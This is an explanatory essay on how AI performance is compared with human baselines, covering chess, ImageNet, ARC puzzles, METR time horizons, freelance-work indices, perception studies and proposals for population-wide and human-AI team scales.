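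Learning from people can also limit a model. One chess model learned from the games of players rated up to 1500 and never surpassed them. To go further, a system needs another way to find out which answers are right, such as checking a proof in Lean or seeing whether it wins a game.

Specialised programs can be just as fast. AlphaZero taught itself chess, starting from random moves, and had a rating just below 3500 in 2017, according to AI Impacts. It passed through the entire human range during training. Chess programs as a whole took 49 years to do this because people spent most of that time inventing methods and waiting for faster computers. A program can pass through the range quickly while learning much less from each game than a person does. According to Barnett, AlphaGo needed about a hundred million games of Go to reach Lee Sedol's level, while Lee had played around 50,000 in his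 life.

The other obvious explanation is money. In a published discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano argued that Go programs could improve so fast because people had invested very little in them before. On that view, a sudden crossing of the human range shows that the field was neglected, not that the range is narrow.

A rough calculation suggests that investment, through faster growth in computing, could account for a large part of the difference between six years in mathematics and 49 in chess. Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast put the growth in effective computing for AI training at 10.7-fold a year, counting chips, spending and better algorithms together. Over five years and eight months, that comes to about 700,000-fold, or a little over 19 doublings. If computing had doubled only every 12 to 18 months, as it did for much of the history of chess programs, the same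 increase would have taken 19 to 29 years. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of faster growth, because the 12 to 18 months counts only hardware, and chess programs also benefited from better algorithms.

The effect of general training is hard to separate from the effect of money, because AI companies have spent most of the money on general systems. Mathematics may also be unusually favourable to AI, because a computer can check a proof, while there is no comparable check on whether someone has run a company well.

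Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. General language models have spent years between the two, rather than a day. But he won a bet about how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the stretch from there to the Riemann hypothesis looks more like the short gap in his diagram than the slow progress of chess programs.

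### Using the human range as a measure of distance

The bottom of the human range is usually somebody who hasn't practised or isn't trying hard. In chess it was a novice, on ImageNet a few friends with limited patience, and on MATH a student who disliked mathematics. Barnett argues that much of the apparent range comes from confusing what people know with how well they can learn. Carlsen has played chess for several hours a day since he was five, so the fair comparison is with others who have done the same.

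Barnett probably goes too far in expecting people with equal background and motivation to learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. The two volunteers who trained to remember digits improved equally fast at first, but one reached 82 digits and the other only about 18. Still, the range of skill among people who have trained seriously must be narrower than the range that includes beginners, and it is more useful for comparing a machine with what human brains can learn to do.

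The top of the human range can also move. Carlsen's record chess rating is probably higher than it would have been without engines to learn from. On ImageNet, machines passed the top of the human range in 2020 rather than 2015 when the comparison is with better-trained people.

A forecaster can still use the range of human skill within a single task, provided that both end points are fixed and the method of building machines stays the same. Someone who knew in 1990 how fast chess programs had been gaining rating points could have made a sensible guess about when they would beat the champion. Using the crossing time for one task to predict another is much less reliable, since the known times run from three years to 49. In July 2025, a forecaster who relied on chess would have expected decades to pass between an IMO gold medal and the proof of a famous conjecture. The previous four years of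 progress in mathematics, from 6.9 per cent on the MATH benchmark to that medal, would have been a better guide.

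## Human scores as a yardstick for AI

Most claims that an AI system has reached human level compare it with a single human score. That score depends on who took the test, how long they had, what they were paid and how they were graded, so the same test can produce a human baseline anywhere from ordinary performance to the best anyone has demonstrated.

### ImageNet's expert

Researchers usually quote a human error rate of 5.1 per cent for ImageNet. The figure comes from Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who labelled 1,500 images after practising on 500 others. A second annotator, who had practised less, got about 12 per cent of 258 images wrong. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 competition, got 6.7 per cent wrong, so it was below human level if Karpathy is the standard and well above it if the second annotator is.

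Karpathy's score is also imprecise. It is based on 1,500 images, which gives a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, so his true error rate could have been between 4.0 and 6.2 per cent. The first network to beat his score, early in 2015, had an error rate of 4.94 per cent, which is within that range.

Karpathy co-wrote the paper that reported his score. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) advise against testing members of the research team. They also criticise a claim in Stanford's AI Index that a program had outperformed people at classifying images, because the study behind it tested one person and didn't explain how.

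Testing one careful expert is a reasonable way to find out whether people can do a task at all. It measures a trained person's best, which in this case was also the best human result demonstrated at the time. It doesn't measure ordinary performance. The untrained volunteers whose scores AI Impacts used did much worse, with a median error rate of 19 per cent.

### What online workers do with ARC puzzles

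The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

*H-ARC* tested 1,729 online workers on these puzzles. They earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly chosen puzzle and described their solution adequately. Most got five puzzles, with three attempts at each. On the harder half of the collection, they solved 64.2 per cent on average.

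| Level | The harder ARC puzzles |
|---|---|
| Ordinary performance | 64.2% solved |
| Own best | Unknown |
| Demonstrated ceiling | 98.8%, if a puzzle counts as solved when anybody solved it |
| Hardware capacity | About 10^15 operations a second |
| Task optimum | 100% |

Individual scores varied widely. A third of the workers solved every puzzle they tried and a sixth solved none. About a quarter left before finishing, which could have distorted the average. It would be 55.9 per cent if they had failed all their remaining puzzles and 68.9 per cent if they had solved them all.

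The figure of 98.8 per cent is the share of puzzles solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each one. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of ten will. The figure shows that nearly all the puzzles are within human reach, but a single person who solved 98.8 per cent of them would be far better than most of the workers.

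In the same study, the best AI program, built on GPT-4o, solved 42 per cent of the puzzles in two attempts, compared with 60.2 per cent for the average worker. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on a separate set of ARC puzzles. If the two sets were about equally hard, o3 had overtaken the average worker but not the workers as a group.

The organisers have since introduced two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 has more difficult grids, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls it the best model the foundation has tested and says the model has become much more efficient at learning to solve unfamiliar environments.

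### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Suppose three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up after eight:

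human time = (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours

METR runs each model on the tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from how long each task takes a human. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. These are the times humans need for the tasks, and the models usually finish several times faster.

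METR's baseline is the ordinary performance of specialists who are new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and warns that someone who knows the code would be quicker. If the baseline used such people and they needed a third of the time, the same model's horizon would fall from 320 minutes to 107.

Most of the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take them eight hours or more. By May 2026 it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

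The human times also leave out failures. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), counting failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because the tasks are harder for people than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in any version of the analysis, since doubling every human time doubles every model's horizon and leaves their growth rate the same. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave its best people the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

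The time a task takes people isn't always a good guide to how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. It is therefore much easier for a model to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

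People often fail at long tasks too, so a 50 per cent success rate is not necessarily low. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead defines the horizon as the task length at which people become more reliable than the model. The title's figure, about 845,000 years, can arise when the human success rate falls with task length about as fast as the model's. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 falls to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date of human-level performance moves only from early to late 2026.

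METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful. The human standard for this task is the judgement of METR's own researchers, who know exactly what they need.

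### Matching a paid professional

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that a human professional has completed for pay. The score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at first. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

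Human level on this scale is below 100 per cent, because a second freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project. If two freelancers are equally good and the evaluators never call a draw, each will match or beat the other half of the time. If the evaluators consider a third of the pairs equally good, the figure rises to two thirds. So 41.3 per cent may be closer to an ordinary professional's level than it sounds. To find out, somebody would have to give the same projects to more freelancers and grade their work in the same way.

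Some employers also use a standard other than a freelancer's accepted work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of them topped its general ranking of AI models. An employee knows what colleagues want and what they have already tried, so this standard is harder to meet than that of a freelancer who sees only the brief.

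### The same AI score above and below human level

These baselines differ in the task as well as the people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the conditions by giving people the same 960 questions in different ways. The questions were about pictures and came from ten existing AI benchmarks. Each had two possible answers. Some participants saw the picture for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes around it, and others could look for as long as they liked. Some read the question before seeing the picture and others only afterwards.

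Suppose a model gets 75 per cent of these questions right:

| How people saw the picture | People's score | The model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds, question afterwards | 66.9% | Above human level |
| 80 milliseconds, question first | 68.7% | Above human level |
| As long as they liked, question afterwards | 75.8% | Just below human level |
| As long as they liked, question first | 81.0% | Below human level |

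That model is invented, but the same problem arises with real ones. Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, and six of those also beat the people who had plenty of time and knew the question. The seven that beat only the first group could be called superhuman or not, depending on how the people were tested, which few benchmark papers report.

Anyone can get half of the answers right by guessing, so the 14-point gap between the two conditions understates the difference in what people knew. If people either know an answer or guess, a score of 66.9 per cent means they knew 34 per cent of the answers, and a score of 81.0 per cent means they knew 62 per cent.

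The widest disagreement is over V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures. Its creators reported a human score of 98.95 per cent, but Kang and colleagues found only 60.6 per cent on a sample of the same items, even under their most generous conditions. Their participants couldn't zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see on a screen. Kang and colleagues recommend giving people the question first and unlimited time as the standard baseline, but warn that this doesn't measure the most people can do.

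### What benchmark papers leave out

Readers often can't tell how researchers obtained a human score. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind:

- 52 gave no human baseline.
- Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested.
- One mentioned a time limit for the people.
- One gave the screen resolution.

The studies may have been careful, but nobody can repeat them from the published descriptions. Cowley and colleagues found similar gaps in the reporting of human scores for SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests. The missing details included how researchers recruited people and how much individuals differed.

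In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate AI models. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the faults Wei's team found, such as small or convenient samples, different test items for people and machines, and no estimate of uncertainty.

Sometimes a benchmark's official answers are at fault. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on topics such as humour, morality and what other people believe. Participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, less than if they had guessed. They rated the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" 69 out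 of 100 for supportiveness on average, but the official answer was "unsupportive".

A model that scored 100 per cent on that test would have beaten people only at predicting the answer key. For questions without an objectively correct answer, Ying and colleagues would instead test whether a model is human-like by comparing the spread of its answers with the spread of people's. A model can be human-level without being human-like, for instance if it solves mathematical problems correctly by a method no person would use.

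### Firestone's fair comparisons

Psychologists who study babies and animals often have to compare minds with different limitations. A baby may drop a favourite toy because she has poor control of her hands, rather than because she doesn't know it will fall. Babies stare for longer than usual at an object that appears to float, which suggests that they know unsupported things fall.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care. An image-recognition program receives every pixel of a picture, whereas a person sees it through a screen and an eye that is sharp only in the middle. The program may also have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can describe the picture freely. If their answers differ, the reason may be one of these constraints rather than a difference in underlying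 competence. Firestone suggests three ways to find out which it is.

Programs seem to see quite differently from people, but the difference can shrink when researchers give the programs some human limits. A photograph of a cat can be changed so slightly that people notice nothing but a program calls it a dog. When Elsayed and colleagues added an imitation of the human retina to several programs, they had to make larger changes to fool the programs, and the altered cats then looked like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.

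Researchers can also give people the same limits as the machine. Programs confidently label some patterns that look meaningless to people, for example as a crossword puzzle. Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns and asked them to choose from a list of the labels available to the program. People tended to choose the program's label more often than chance would predict.

A fair test sometimes requires different materials for people and programs. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a picture, but they suddenly fail when the piece shrinks below a critical size. Programs seemed fundamentally different because they got worse only gradually. When Funke and colleagues let the programs select their own pieces, the programs also failed suddenly.

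The method can also confirm a difference. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The networks chose between the same two answers as people and had no trouble with several similar tasks. Firestone concludes that the difference was probably deep, though the finding applied to the networks of the time.

Equal constraints make more sense for a scientist studying whether a program processes images the way people do than for a hospital choosing a program to read X-rays. The hospital should not blur the program's input to match a radiologist's eyesight, because the program won't have that limitation in use. Likewise, a hospital testing its radiologists should let them zoom in, as they can at work.

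In *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), Canaan, Salge and colleagues doubt that any contest between people and AI could be completely fair. They could point to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which beat two professionals when it could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas hidden from both sides. After its developers made it move a camera around the map as people do, it lost a public match to one of the two professionals. Critics still complained that it controlled its units with inhuman efficiency. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a system could have human-level intelligence in a meaningful sense only if it were very close to human in body, mind and social life.

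That argument counts against using a game to measure intelligence in general, but it goes too far for most purposes, because we can still ask who wins under stated rules. For example, the change to AlphaStar's view was useful because it gave some idea of how much the program had depended on seeing everything, though one match can't settle the question.

### Machine failures and idealised people

Poor test conditions can hide what a language model can do. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are quick to suspect that a machine's success is superficial, but much slower to consider that its failure might be superficial too. They describe a study in which people beat language models at handling sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they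 did as well as people or better.

The wording of a question can have the same effect. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked language models which of two sentences was better English, such as "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They also measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence. The probabilities were often more accurate than the answers, so some models could tell the sentences apart but not answer a question about them. Models can also fail when they have too little room to reason before answering, as with long multiplication.

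This kind of reasoning could be used to explain away every failure. Lampinen's experiment avoids that problem because he changed the condition he thought was responsible, and the models improved. An excuse that nobody has tested this way shouldn't count for much.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a machine's ability because it works differently from a person's. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no school has ever taught that method, but one that has only memorised a table of sums can't, because it will fail on sums outside the table.

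The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a bias on the human side. He calls it "anthropofabulation", and it means scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, applies it to the complaint that AI needs far more examples than people. Someone might say that a baby learns to recognise a toy after playing with it once. But people see at least 10 separate images a second, so ten minutes of play would provide:

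10 minutes × 60 seconds × 10 images = 6,000 images

The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner thinks a fair count of examples could be in the tens of thousands. That count probably favors the machines too much, because consecutive views of a toy are nearly identical and teach much less than the same number of different photographs. But he is right that someone who has looked at a toy from every side for ten minutes has seen more than "one example".

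People's explanations for their decisions may also be less reliable than they seem. Buckner cites evidence that people often infer their reasons afterwards. Critics often object that neural networks can't explain themselves, but this assumes that people can observe and report their own reasoning. A fair test would check whether explanations from people and from networks correctly predict what each does next.

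### Which human to compare with

In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (2024), the economist Jason Collins points out that benchmarks compare AI with real people, while debates about replacing people often compare it with an ideal doctor who has plenty of time and a good bedside manner. One study gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on Reddit. Evaluators rated 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22 per cent of the doctors'. One doctor told a person worried about cancer to "stop googling". The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211.

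Ordinary performance is the right comparison when deciding whether a machine should do a job. A patient who would otherwise get a brief reply from a tired doctor isn't helped by an excellent doctor elsewhere. Similarly, a self-driving car's safety should be compared with that of the drivers it would replace, including drunk and distracted ones. But ordinary performance has to be measured in the job in question. Doctors who answer strangers on Reddit for free may take far more care with their own patients, so the study of those Reddit replies can't show whether a clinic should replace its staff.

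Doctors and a program can also have the same average error rate but different patterns of error. If a thousand doctors each make a different mistake, a second opinion will catch many of those mistakes, whereas a single program used by a thousand clinics may make the same mistake at every one.

The best performance humans have demonstrated is a better comparison than the average for predicting discoveries. An open mathematical problem is one the best mathematicians haven't solved, so a model that beats the average mathematician may still solve nothing new. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, uses something close to this standard. At least two experts attempt each task after spending 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, and the best attempt becomes the baseline, which is harder to beat than an average. A model exactly as good as the experts would beat one of them half the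 time, but the better of two only a third of the time.

However, a machine may not need to outperform the best person to make a discovery. Companies can run thousands of copies of a model on one problem, and a model may combine knowledge from fields that no one person has studied together. A machine that reaches the ceiling could make discoveries the way a great scientist does, but machines could start making discoveries before then by other means.

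No human score has special significance for predicting how fast AI will progress. The average human score on the ARC puzzles would have been different if the workers had earned more or had only one attempt, but neither change would have affected any machine's score. Chess programs gained rating points about as quickly after passing the human champions as before. Someone who expects AI to slow down at human level therefore needs to explain what role people play in its progress.

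Such reasons exist in some cases. A model that learns only by imitating people may stop near their level, as one of the chess models trained on amateur games did. If people grade its work, it may stop improving once they can't tell good answers from better ones. A benchmark can also make progress seem to slow when only the score has stopped rising. If 5 per cent of its official answers are wrong, even a perfect model will score only 95 per cent.

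### Scales for the whole population

Choosing people more systematically can make baselines less arbitrary. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. This would give a much better picture of ordinary performance than testing a few colleagues or whichever online workers are available. The sample excludes adults with less schooling because the aim is to measure abilities that usually depend on education.

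Romero and colleagues want to use everyone in the world as the reference. They rate a question by the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

level = −log10 p

A question is at level 1 if 10 per cent of people can answer it, level 2 if 1 per cent can, and level 3 if one person in a thousand can. An AI system would then have a level for each ability, such as reasoning or knowledge, and the levels would mean the same thing on every benchmark.

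Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how that population would score, based on existing test results from particular groups. They checked the method by giving the models one subgroup's results and asking them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning questions, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Using the subgroup's score as the prediction would have given an error of about 7 points.

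On TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The predictions correlated with the real results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, whereas the subgroups' own scores correlated at about 0.83. The language models' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse for these questions, which is a serious problem for a method meant to extend results from one country to the whole world.

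The levels were also not equally spaced. The researchers had started from difficulty ratings in which each step up was supposed to divide the share of people who could solve a question by ten. Each step actually divided that share by about 32 for questions that were hard mainly because of their length, and barely changed it for comprehension questions.

Even a perfect version of this scale would have an upper limit. With about 8 billion people in the world, a question that exactly one person can answer is at level 9.9, and one that nobody can answer has no level. The scale therefore could not have shown how far a machine was from proving the Riemann hypothesis.

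### Distance from the optimum

When the best possible performance on a task is known, it can replace the human baseline. A tablebase gives the right result for a chess endgame regardless of how people would play it, so programs' blunder rates can be compared across studies. This standard remains useful after machines overtake people. It can distinguish a program that blunders once in a thousand moves from one that blunders once in a million, while a comparison with human players would show only that both are superhuman.

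Most work has no known optimum. Nobody can say what the best possible logo or business plan would be, so the Remote Labor Index compares the AI's work with a professional's. Even where the optimum is clear, how far an AI falls short of it may be a poor measure of its usefulness. The optimum for driving is no avoidable crashes, but a self-driving car that has some can still be much safer than the driver it replaces.

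### Measuring people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to the contest itself. They argue that tests of AI against people encourage companies to build replacements for workers, when a better question is how much more people can achieve with AI's help. Such a test needs three scores:

gain from working together = team's score − the better of the person's score and the AI's score alone

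Working with AI can improve or worsen performance. In one study, people and AI together judged the quality of published medical evidence with 89 to 96 per cent accuracy, better than either alone. But Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that making an AI more accurate can make the team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when a more complex system will be wrong. The way people use AI also matters. In a study of creative work, non-experts produced better writing when a language model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when it wrote the draft for them.

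Because these tests are slow and expensive, Kulveit and colleagues would keep ordinary benchmarks for quick checks, use simulated people while developing a product, and test real people before releasing it. Simulated people are a weak substitute, since they probably don't get as tired or make as many biased judgements as real ones.

Team scores still require a choice of human baseline, because a novice and an expert will gain different amounts from the same AI. They also become less informative when the AI is much better than its partner. Someone who overrules a modern chess engine will nearly always make its play worse, so the team's score would mostly measure how often the person accepted the engine's moves.
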